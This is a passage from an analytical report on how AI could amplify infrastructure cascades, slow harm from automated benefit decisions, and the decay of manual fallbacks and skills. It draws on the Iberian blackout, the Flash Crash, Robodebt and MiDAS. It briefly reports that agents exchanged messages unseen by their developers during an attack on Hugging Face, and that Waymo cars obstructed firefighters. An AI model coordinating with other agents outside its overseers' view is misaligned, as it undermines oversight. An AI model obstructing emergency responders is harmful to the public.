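The dispute is hard to settle because decades without a disaster are compatible with both views. Scott Sagan sided with Perrow in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) after finding a series of alarming near misses in the US nuclear weapons programme, which had seemed highly reliable. The Berkeley research still shows that management can make accidents much rarer. But its methods may be harder to apply to an AI model that the vendor replaces every few months, because they depend on staff knowing their equipment intimately.

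### The branching model

A simple model shows how much difference a small change in coupling can make. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average. The first failure causes λ others, those cause λ² more, and so on:

expected total = 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ), if λ is below 1

The expected total is 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 means each failure directly causes only 10% more failures on average, but the expected total grows tenfold. If λ is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite in the model, although a real cascade is limited by the number of things that can fail.

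*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the model to several kinds of failure that affect each other. It replaces λ with a table. For each pair of kinds, the table gives the average number of failures of one kind that a single failure of the other causes. The cascade dies out if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the cascade's overall growth rate, is below 1.

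Regulators who each watch one sector can underestimate how far failures spread. Suppose each failure in the power grid causes an average of 0.5 further failures in the grid and 0.4 in telecoms, and each telecoms failure causes 0.5 in telecoms and 0.4 in the grid. Each failure then causes an average of 0.9 more across the two sectors, so one initial failure leads to an expected total of 10, including the first. An energy regulator who counted only failures within the grid would measure 0.5 and expect a total of 2.

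### Estimates from 14 years of line outages

*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) estimates λ from a large North American utility's records of 10,942 automatic power line outages. It treats an outage as the start of a new cascade if at least an hour has passed since the last one. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation, whose outages count as "children" of the previous generation's. This method produced 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped after the first generation.

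| Cascades | λ | Expected total per initial outage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Not related to weather | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Related to weather | 0.55 | 2.2 |

These values are well below 1, but cascading still raised the share of events with more than five line outages from 0.2% to 2.7%. The weather figure probably overstates cascading, because a storm keeps knocking down lines directly. If two trees fell on separate lines, Dobson and colleagues' method would count the second outage as caused by the first.

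A constant λ also makes large cascades look much rarer than they are. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) found in the same records that the longer a cascade has lasted, the more likely it is to continue, presumably because each outage weakens the grid. About 16% of cascades get past the first generation. If the chance of continuing stayed at 16%, only one cascade in about 15 million would reach a tenth generation. Under the formula Dobson fitted to the data, the share is 0.5% (one in 200), and 3.7% during storms. The data come from one utility, and other grids may behave differently.

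### Buldyrev's interdependent networks

In the branching model, damage grows steadily as λ rises. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) shows mathematically that two networks that depend on each other can instead collapse abruptly.

One model of cascading failure has two networks of equal size, such as a network of power stations and a network of communication centres. Each node is paired with one node in the other network. It works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving piece of its own network. The cascade starts when some power stations fail at random. Their partners fail, which breaks the communication network into pieces. The centres in the smaller pieces then fail too, as do the power stations paired with them, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

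If the links within each network are random, the share of nodes that survive, *S*, satisfies:

one network alone: *S* = *p* × (1 − exp(−*kS*))

two interdependent networks: *S* = *p* × (1 − exp(−*kS*))²

Here *p* is the share of nodes left after the initial damage and *k* is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually and keeps a connected core until the damage has removed 75% of the nodes. The interdependent pair collapses once the damage exceeds about 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to zero, so the size of the surviving network would give operators little warning.

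Real grids differ from this model. A phone mast with a battery can keep working when its power supply fails, and many power stations can run for a while without outside data. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found later in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network.

Unlike in the model, electrical failures also don't spread from neighbour to neighbour. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, some of them far away. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) measured the distance between successive generations of outages at the same utility. In 60% of cases, the next outage was neither on the same line nor on a neighbouring one, and half of the distances were more than 100 miles.

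Finally, the model includes communications only as a source of failure, although operators also use them to stop cascades. Korkali and colleagues (2017) compared the model with more realistic simulations of a power grid and its control network. In all but the most extreme case they simulated, coupling the grid more closely to its control network made it less vulnerable. Abrupt collapse is therefore a serious possibility in principle, but the model can't reliably predict whether it would happen in a particular grid.

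### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of faults in voltage control, and modern AI was not among the causes.

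Voltage in a grid depends partly on reactive power, which does no useful work but raises the voltage where equipment supplies it and lowers the voltage where equipment absorbs it. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. That morning, the Spanish and French operators had calmed a series of oscillations with measures that also reduced the load on some lines. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits.

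Several things that should have held the voltage down did not. Absorbing reactive power lowers voltage, but many wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they cut output they also absorbed less. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, but staff had to connect them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

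Generators disconnect automatically to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high. Each one that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
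| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The blackout was complete by 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first loss, according to Digital Substation. It also reports that the grid had been "N-1 secure" that morning, meaning it could survive the loss of any single component. The blackout involved many losses with a shared cause, which that test does not cover.

The automatic defences made little difference because they were designed for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. They work by disconnecting customers, but customers also absorb reactive power, so disconnecting them can raise the voltage further.

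Much of this fits Perrow's theory. Measures to damp oscillations contributed to a voltage problem, and the final stage was far too fast for people to intervene. But this accident was probably avoidable, because ENTSO-E also found ordinary shortcomings, such as protection settings that did not meet the requirements, and concluded that the remedies are already technically feasible.

### How the blackout reached other sectors

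The cascade slowed sharply when it left the grid. *Iberia blackout* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) reports that trains, metros, lifts, traffic lights and electronic payments stopped at once. But mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators* describes service getting steadily worse as the masts' batteries ran down.

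Some backup generators then failed because fuel tankers could not refill them. Petrol stations had closed because their pumps had no power, and traffic jams blocked the roads. No single operator controlled these conditions. The generators could replace grid power for a few hours, but refuelling them required pumps and roads that also depended on the grid.

Hospitals, the water supply and the core of the internet kept working during the Iberian blackout. Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic to core internet infrastructure fell by up to 70% but did not stop. Beck Peccoz found that airports also had power, but PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* reports that most flights were cancelled. It also reports that the blackout affected 60 million people and that power took between six and 24 hours to restore. If the outage had lasted several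 days, more of the generators would have run out of fuel.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The crash began with a fund's trading program that followed one fixed rule, and modern AI did not cause it.

The program had to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. It sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon started reselling them. With few other buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, for example,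 the program would sell 5,400 a minute instead of 1,800, even if the extra trades were the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, according to the regulators' report quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010). At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose.

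The program kept selling into the rising market after the pause, until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore more likely worked by giving buyers time to return than by stopping the program. Buyers might have returned anyway, but slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010), the two US market regulators, also date the rebound to the pause.

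The safeguard covered only that exchange. A second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at about the same time. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the fall never triggered the circuit breakers meant to halt the whole market. Regulators later tested trading pauses for individual shares on every US exchange.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it, and that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The programs apparently behaved as they did on any other day, so testing each one alone might have found nothing wrong.

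### When protection spreads the failure

Automatic protection stopped the E-Mini cascade but drove the one in Spain. The exchange halted E-Mini trading for everyone at once, so no trader gained or lost by stopping first. Spain's generators disconnected individually to protect themselves, which made conditions worse for those still connected. Thapa and colleagues warn of a similar paradox with AI, in which several protective systems react to each other and amplify a disturbance.

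Isolation works best when it removes a source of trouble, as when the FAA's contractor blocked two faulty routers. It works badly when it removes something the system depends on. It can also harm whoever is cut off. Once the power lines to France had disconnected, Spain and Portugal had no help from the rest of the European grid, which itself had no significant disturbance.

Pausing a system is less disruptive than isolating it, though many systems cannot be paused. A market can stop for five seconds with little harm, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, so its protection must act while the grid is running.

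### What AI would change

AI could raise or lower λ, the average number of further failures each failure causes, depending largely on whether it helps or hinders the people who interrupt a cascade. Suppose each failure would cause an average of 1.2 others without intervention, and staff now stop 60% of these in time. λ is then 0.48.

| Situation | Share stopped in time | λ | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
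| Today | 60% | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| AI acts faster than staff can follow | 20% | 0.96 | 25 |
| AI detects faults earlier | 80% | 0.24 | 1.3 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Going from 60% to 80% prevents less than one failure on average, while dropping to 20% adds 23.

Thapa and colleagues argue that failures between physical systems often take hours to spread, which leaves time to respond, but that AI could pass them on at the speed of software. This speed matters most for the slower links, since failures can also spread in seconds without AI, as they did when the Iberian grid collapsed. For example, if a water company's staff decide when to run its pumps, they can question a wrong electricity forecast before acting on it. If an AI agent schedules the pumps directly from the forecast, the error causes a surge in demand before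 anyone has looked at it.

The same example involves a new data link between sectors. The water company already depended on the grid for power. Now the grid's load also depends on the company's software, which in turn depends on the grid's forecast. Each such link adds to the cross-sector failures that a single regulator would not count. These links are harder to find than a power cable because they may exist only in a supplier's settings.

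Agents that react to one another could cause events like the Flash Crash in other settings. In RAND's grid simulations, operators without AI struggled to respond to those who had it, which suggests one way this could happen. Agents can also influence each other when their developers believe they are separate, as OpenAI's did when they exchanged messages during the attack on Hugging Face. To find such effects, developers would need to test agents together under stress, but companies that compete or belong to different sectors have little reason to arrange this.

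AI could also help prevent cascades. Stopping cascading electrical failures is one of the split-second tasks that Sharma and Pursiainen would leave to automation. In Spain, automatic switching of the shunt reactors might have delayed the cascade, though that requires only conventional controls.

Earlier detection would have helped less in that blackout than one might expect, because the first significant voltage changes appeared at 10:30, two hours beforehand, and operators had noticed the oscillations and acted on them. It was harder to foresee that the remedy would leave the grid more exposed to high voltage. An AI that could quickly simulate such side effects would be valuable, but it would have to work in conditions unlike its training data, since this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

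### Has AI triggered a cascade across sectors?

Nobody appears to have documented a cascade that began with an AI failure in one infrastructure sector and spread to others, but there is little evidence either way. In their review of research up to January 2026, Thapa and colleagues coded 157 sources on new capabilities for attack and defence but only 23 on the spread of failures between systems. They attribute the gap to how hard such cascades are to observe and confirm.

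AI has already spread a failure that began in another system. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled, spreading the failure from power to transport and emergency services. Some of the cars also blocked firefighters heading for the burning substation, which carried the failure back towards the power system. It went no further, partly because the cars could eventually move or be towed. Older vehicles would not have spread the failure in the same way.

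Recent simulations of ordinary cascades are fairly reassuring. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) modelled four weather disasters, using records of past power cuts to set the initial damage. In the mildest, the number of failed parts rose from 68 to 93 as the failure spread between the networks. In the most severe, it rose from 158 to 179. Most of the failures came from the initial damage, and every cascade stopped within three steps. If we treat these cascades as branching processes, each failure caused an average of about 0.12 to 0.27 further failures (λ), close to the values that Dobson and colleagues estimated from real outages.

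That study did not model AI, and Dobson and colleagues point out that existing simulations represent only some of the dozens of ways a power failure can spread. For example, a simulation from before April 2025 that included only overloaded lines would have missed the rising voltage that brought down the Spanish grid.

Arguments for much larger AI cascades therefore rest mainly on reasoning. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that shared models and fast connections could turn local errors into widespread ones. They add that separate evidence is needed for the first failure, its spread, the failure of each safeguard and the loss of any way to recover. There is good evidence that AI systems fail and that infrastructure failures spread, but there is no measurement of λ in a system where AI agents connect several sectors. Operators could start measuring it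 by recording which outages followed which, as power companies already do for their lines.

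## Slow harm from automated decisions in public services

A cascade interrupts a service, so people notice it. Software that decides who may receive a benefit, or who owes money to the state, can harm people for years while it runs exactly as its owners intended. Each error affects one household and looks like a private dispute with an office. The total harm grows with time:

people wronged = decisions per month × share that are wrong × months until someone stops the system

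Three government programmes show how large that total can become. Australia demanded repayment of welfare benefits through its Robodebt scheme, Michigan accused unemployed people of fraud through its MiDAS system, and the Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare benefits from parents. Only the Dutch authority used machine learning, and only for part of the process.

### One rule for every claimant

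Robodebt compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains on Austaxpolicy that this assumed stable earnings, which casual workers and students often do not have.

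Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income while studying. The software averages her earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 and must repay A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she studied. She receives a bill for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

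MiDAS spread quarterly income over the weeks in much the same way, according to a 2018 court opinion in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. It then went further and decided whether the claimant had lied. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out the steps:

1. A discrepancy in the records triggered a questionnaire.
2. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 by post, the software recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she indicated that any mistake was unintentional.
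3. The software demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times as much.
4. If she did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

The software had no means of telling a lie from a mistake.

### Who has to prove the error

Both programmes made the accused disprove the debt. Robodebt went back as far as 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), so people could need payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, describes others who could not answer the letters because of disability or distress.

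In Michigan, some people did not know they had been accused. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

People who protested a bill on time could still lose money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes a man who met the deadline to protest a $19,910 bill. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, then concluded in September that he had been entitled to all his benefits.

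In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), Michigan's Talent Investment Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that ended in an appeal and 62,784 in which the person never appealed. The agency reviewed the cases without appeals and reversed most of them, so officials would usually have been wrong to treat the lack of an appeal as an admission.

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases | Reversed |
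|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | About 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, so they may have owed the overpayment but not the penalty. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that rate as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

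The lower figure for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, although the result was still poor and the agency did not assign cases at random. The district court found that staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the software. Staff who did so would have repeated the software's errors even without automation bias.

### How officials dealt with warnings

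Robodebt was already under heavy criticism by the end of 2016, according to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. The government kept averaging people's incomes until November 2019. Tribunals had repeatedly ruled against the method, but each decision settled only one person's debt, and the first-tier tribunal did not publish its decisions, so claimants could not learn that others had won on the same point.

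The government also avoided a test case. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, which left nothing for a judge to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a court order that November declaring her debt invalid, and this brought the scheme down. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records the government's later admission that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging. The royal commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the legal problem hidden, according to extracts in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

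Michigan's system ended sooner because staff objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, FOX 17 (2016) reports. That August, the agency's director switched off the automatic fraud findings after staff warned her that they were too frequent. A month later, she still told the US Department of Labor that the rules did not forbid automatic findings. The department concluded in November that the findings broke federal regulations.

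Switching off the software stopped new accusations but left the old ones in place. The agency re-examined those only under pressure from a federal review, a lawsuit and a member of Congress.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. If a parent had not paid her full share of the childcare bill, or could not document it, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had failed to pay or document a few hundred euros could end up owing tens of thousands.

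From 2013, the authority also used a model trained on past claims to score new ones for risk. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The model helped officials choose whom to examine, and the repayment rule made the result ruinous. Many other parents came under suspicion without the model, because investigators stopped payments to everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

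Appeals did little to contain the harm, since the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. An internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers set her memo aside. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority the same year. The parents' lawyers, two members of parliament, and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws eventually exposed the scale of the problem. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

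### Scale and redress

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed averaging rule | Machine learning to select some claims, then officials applying a strict rule | Fixed logic trees |
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | About 40,000 wrongly accused |
| Error rate | No averaged debt had a legal basis | No reliable overall figure | About 70% of fraud findings without an appeal |
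| Duration | About four years | More than a decade | 22 months |
| What ended it | A test case in court | Lawyers, journalists and parliament | Warnings from staff |
| Main redress | Refunds, cancelled debts and A$587 million in compensation | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |

The number of Robodebt victims is disputed. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000, but the document is a political statement about a previous government, and the court's figure is better supported.

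Money arrived late in all three countries. Australia's first settlement cancelled A$398 million of debts and provided A$721 million in refunds but only A$112 million in compensation, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*. The Federal Court of Australia later set that settlement aside because of evidence from the royal commission, according to its *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In June 2026, it approved another A$475 million. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Victims again had to notice a letter and answer it in time, because those who did not register by the deadline get nothing from the new fund.

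Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that Michigan's settlement covered only about 3,000 people. This is partly because a time limit restricted the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, although the system had been running since 2013 (State of Michigan, 2022). Carr also describes foreclosures and bankruptcies, which a refund years later does not undo.

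### Does the lesson apply to machine learning?

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's central calculation was simple division. Much of what went wrong would have been the same with a learned model, because the burden of proof, the unread letters, the isolated complaints and the officials' defence of the results all came from the institutions.

Errors in a learned model could be harder to find and correct. Anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could work out by hand why it failed, and one legal argument applied to every debt calculated by averaging income. A learned model has no single rule for a court to strike down, and its errors may fall mainly on a group that nobody thought to check. However, a well-tested model should be wrong far less often than MiDAS was.

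UnitedHealth runs private plans within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older Americans. A subsidiary developed nH Predict, a learned model that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital by comparing her with millions of earlier patients. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients and their families allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed and dismissed the rest. He did not decide whether the allegations were true or order the company to stop using the model.

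The plaintiffs claim that patients win more than 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Even if both figures are right, the success rate does not show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong, because patients with the strongest cases may be more likely to appeal. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the model caused it or that the refusals were mistaken.

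Delay also matters more here than in a dispute over a debt, because the insurer can reimburse a family that paid for nursing care but cannot restore the weeks of treatment a patient missed.

### Audits, error statistics and suspension during appeal

The main weakness of appeals as a warning is that most people never appeal. Random audits avoid this problem. If 70% of a system's fraud findings are wrong and an auditor investigates 20 of them properly, there is a 98% chance that at least ten will prove wrong. MiDAS produced about 44,000 findings that the agency later reversed, or roughly 2,000 a month. If an audit in the first month had led to a shutdown by the end of the third, there would have been about 6,000 such findings. The auditor would have to look for evidence of intent, because checking files against the same logic trees would not reveal the errors. Rarer errors would need a larger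 sample, just as rare software faults need a larger test group.

Error rates for each group can reveal a serious problem that a low average hides. Suppose a model assesses 100,000 people and wrongly accuses 10% of a minority of 5,000 but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is about 1%. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten people from the minority and probably one error among them, which could easily be put down to chance. An auditor who sampled 100 people from each group could expect ten errors in the minority and none or one in the rest. To sample this way, the agency has to know who belongs to which group, and privacy law may limit what it can record.

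Suspending collection during an appeal reduces the harm even before anyone finds the fault in the system. It would have protected Bauserman's tax refund. It also gives the agency a reason to decide appeals quickly, because it cannot collect until it has ruled. But people who did commit fraud can delay repayment by appealing, and people who do not appeal get no protection. An agency could protect more people by requiring evidence before it accuses anyone. Michigan now forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer has identified.

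The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which would help detect harm sooner. It urged the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions, and to open the business rules and algorithms behind them to independent experts. It also wanted Services Australia, which runs the welfare system, to alert senior officials to important tribunal rulings and generally not to pursue disputed debts. These measures would make it harder for an agency to treat many identical complaints as unrelated misunderstandings.

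### What these cases do to the record

Michigan Radio's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) reports that MiDAS affected up to 40,000 people. The AI Incident Database lists it as a single incident, number 373, so a count of entries gives it the same weight as a robot hitting a bus shelter. Measured by how many people they affected and for how long, MiDAS and Robodebt are among the most severe failures of automated decision-making on record. The New Daily (2026) reports that some Robodebt victims went without food or took their own lives.

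Excluding both systems is one way to defend the claim that AI incidents have been limited. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch scandal is harder to exclude, although much of its harm came from the repayment rule rather than the model. But a narrow definition of AI does not show that human oversight and appeals would have contained such failures. All three programmes had staff who could intervene and a formal route of appeal, yet the harm continued for between 22 months and more than a decade.

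Slow harm on this scale can also happen without AI. A separate Australian error in assigning income to benefit periods produced unlawful debts of A$4.31 billion and affected almost three million people, according to the University of Sydney (2025). Replacing a bad rule with an accurate model could therefore reduce the harm, but this will depend on whether the agency checks the model's decisions itself or waits for wronged people to complain.

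## Fallback, shutdown and recovery

Once someone stops a faulty system, the service still has to continue without it. How much harm follows depends on how long people can manage with a fallback and how long the repair takes:

hours of serious loss = repair time − time the fallback lasts (or zero, if the fallback lasts longer)

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its operating theatres and can run safely on paper for eight hours. If the system fails and the vendor needs ten hours to repair it, patients face two hours of serious disruption. If the hospital can manage on paper for only four hours, the same fault causes six hours of disruption, three times as many.

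### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, in a cyberattack that did not involve AI, hackers took over control-room computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not simply close the breakers again.

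The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The control systems took far longer to repair, and for months the companies ran parts of their networks without full remote control, which kept staff occupied at the substations.

The outage cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours, a loss of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. If the breakers had worked only by remote control and the repair had taken a week, the loss would have been 28 times as large. Crews could restore power by hand because the breakers had manual controls, the companies still employed enough people who could use them, and the substations could be reached by road. A grid company that has cut its field crews might take much longer to restore power, even with the same breakers.

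### Norsk Hydro's return to paper

In March 2019, ransomware hit about 22,000 computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, across 170 sites in 40 countries. Ransomware encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. The company refused to pay and had to manage without its computers while it rebuilt its systems from backups.

Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium into parts had more trouble because it needed its computers to see what customers had ordered. A week after the attack, most of that division was producing at 70–80% of its normal rate, but the unit that makes building systems had almost stopped. At some plants, retired employees who remembered the older methods came back to help.

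Norsk Hydro's fallback kept most of the company working, but it was slow and expensive. The company put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner, or about $40 million. It later estimated the cost for the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million kroner.

Like Norsk Hydro's order records, an AI system that plans, sorts or forecasts is harder to replace with manual work than the remote control of a circuit breaker. A trained person on site can close a breaker in a single action, but staff replacing a planning system need current data, a method for working through it, and enough people to do so at the necessary speed.

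### How a fallback decays

A fallback can disappear while the AI is working well, because nobody needs it. This usually happens through ordinary decisions, such as cancelling the contract for an old system or not replacing a clerk who retires.

The effects of losing staff and losing skill multiply. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. It once had 50 employees who each processed 20 claims a day by hand. With an AI system, its 15 employees can together process up to 1,100 a day. The system then fails for ten working days.

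| Staff | Claims each can process by hand | Processed per day | Backlog after ten days | Days to clear it once the AI returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 7,000 | 70 |
| 15, out of practice | 12 | 180 | 8,200 | 82 |

The last column shows why spare capacity matters. The office can process only 100 claims a day beyond the new ones, so a two-week failure delays some claimants for months. If it could process 1,500 claims a day in total with the AI running, it would clear the backlog of 8,200 claims in less than 17 days.

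Written procedures decay less visibly. A manual may give the telephone number of someone who has left, or describe equipment the company has replaced. The only copy may be on the network that has failed. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, adds that staff may have trained too long ago to remember the procedure, or that advances in AI may have made it obsolete.

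### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medicine has the best measurements of whether skill fades. An endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), that directly measured how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it.

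That study used past records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers in The Hospitalist. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

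The software may not have caused the fall. Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have differed before and after the software arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 after its arrival, and that busier doctors might miss more. Budzyń and two co-authors later described their study as hypothesis-generating, not definitive.

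A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

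| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, but the trial could have missed a real loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes both a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to roughly 31%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors' skills could also have changed for other reasons during the three-and-a-half-year trial.

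The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the software is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a sudden outage, when doctors would still be used to the software's help, and the Norwegian result is more relevant to a permanent withdrawal.

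Doctors who learn with AI from the start may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists. A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reasonably calls the evidence on lost skill inconsistent.

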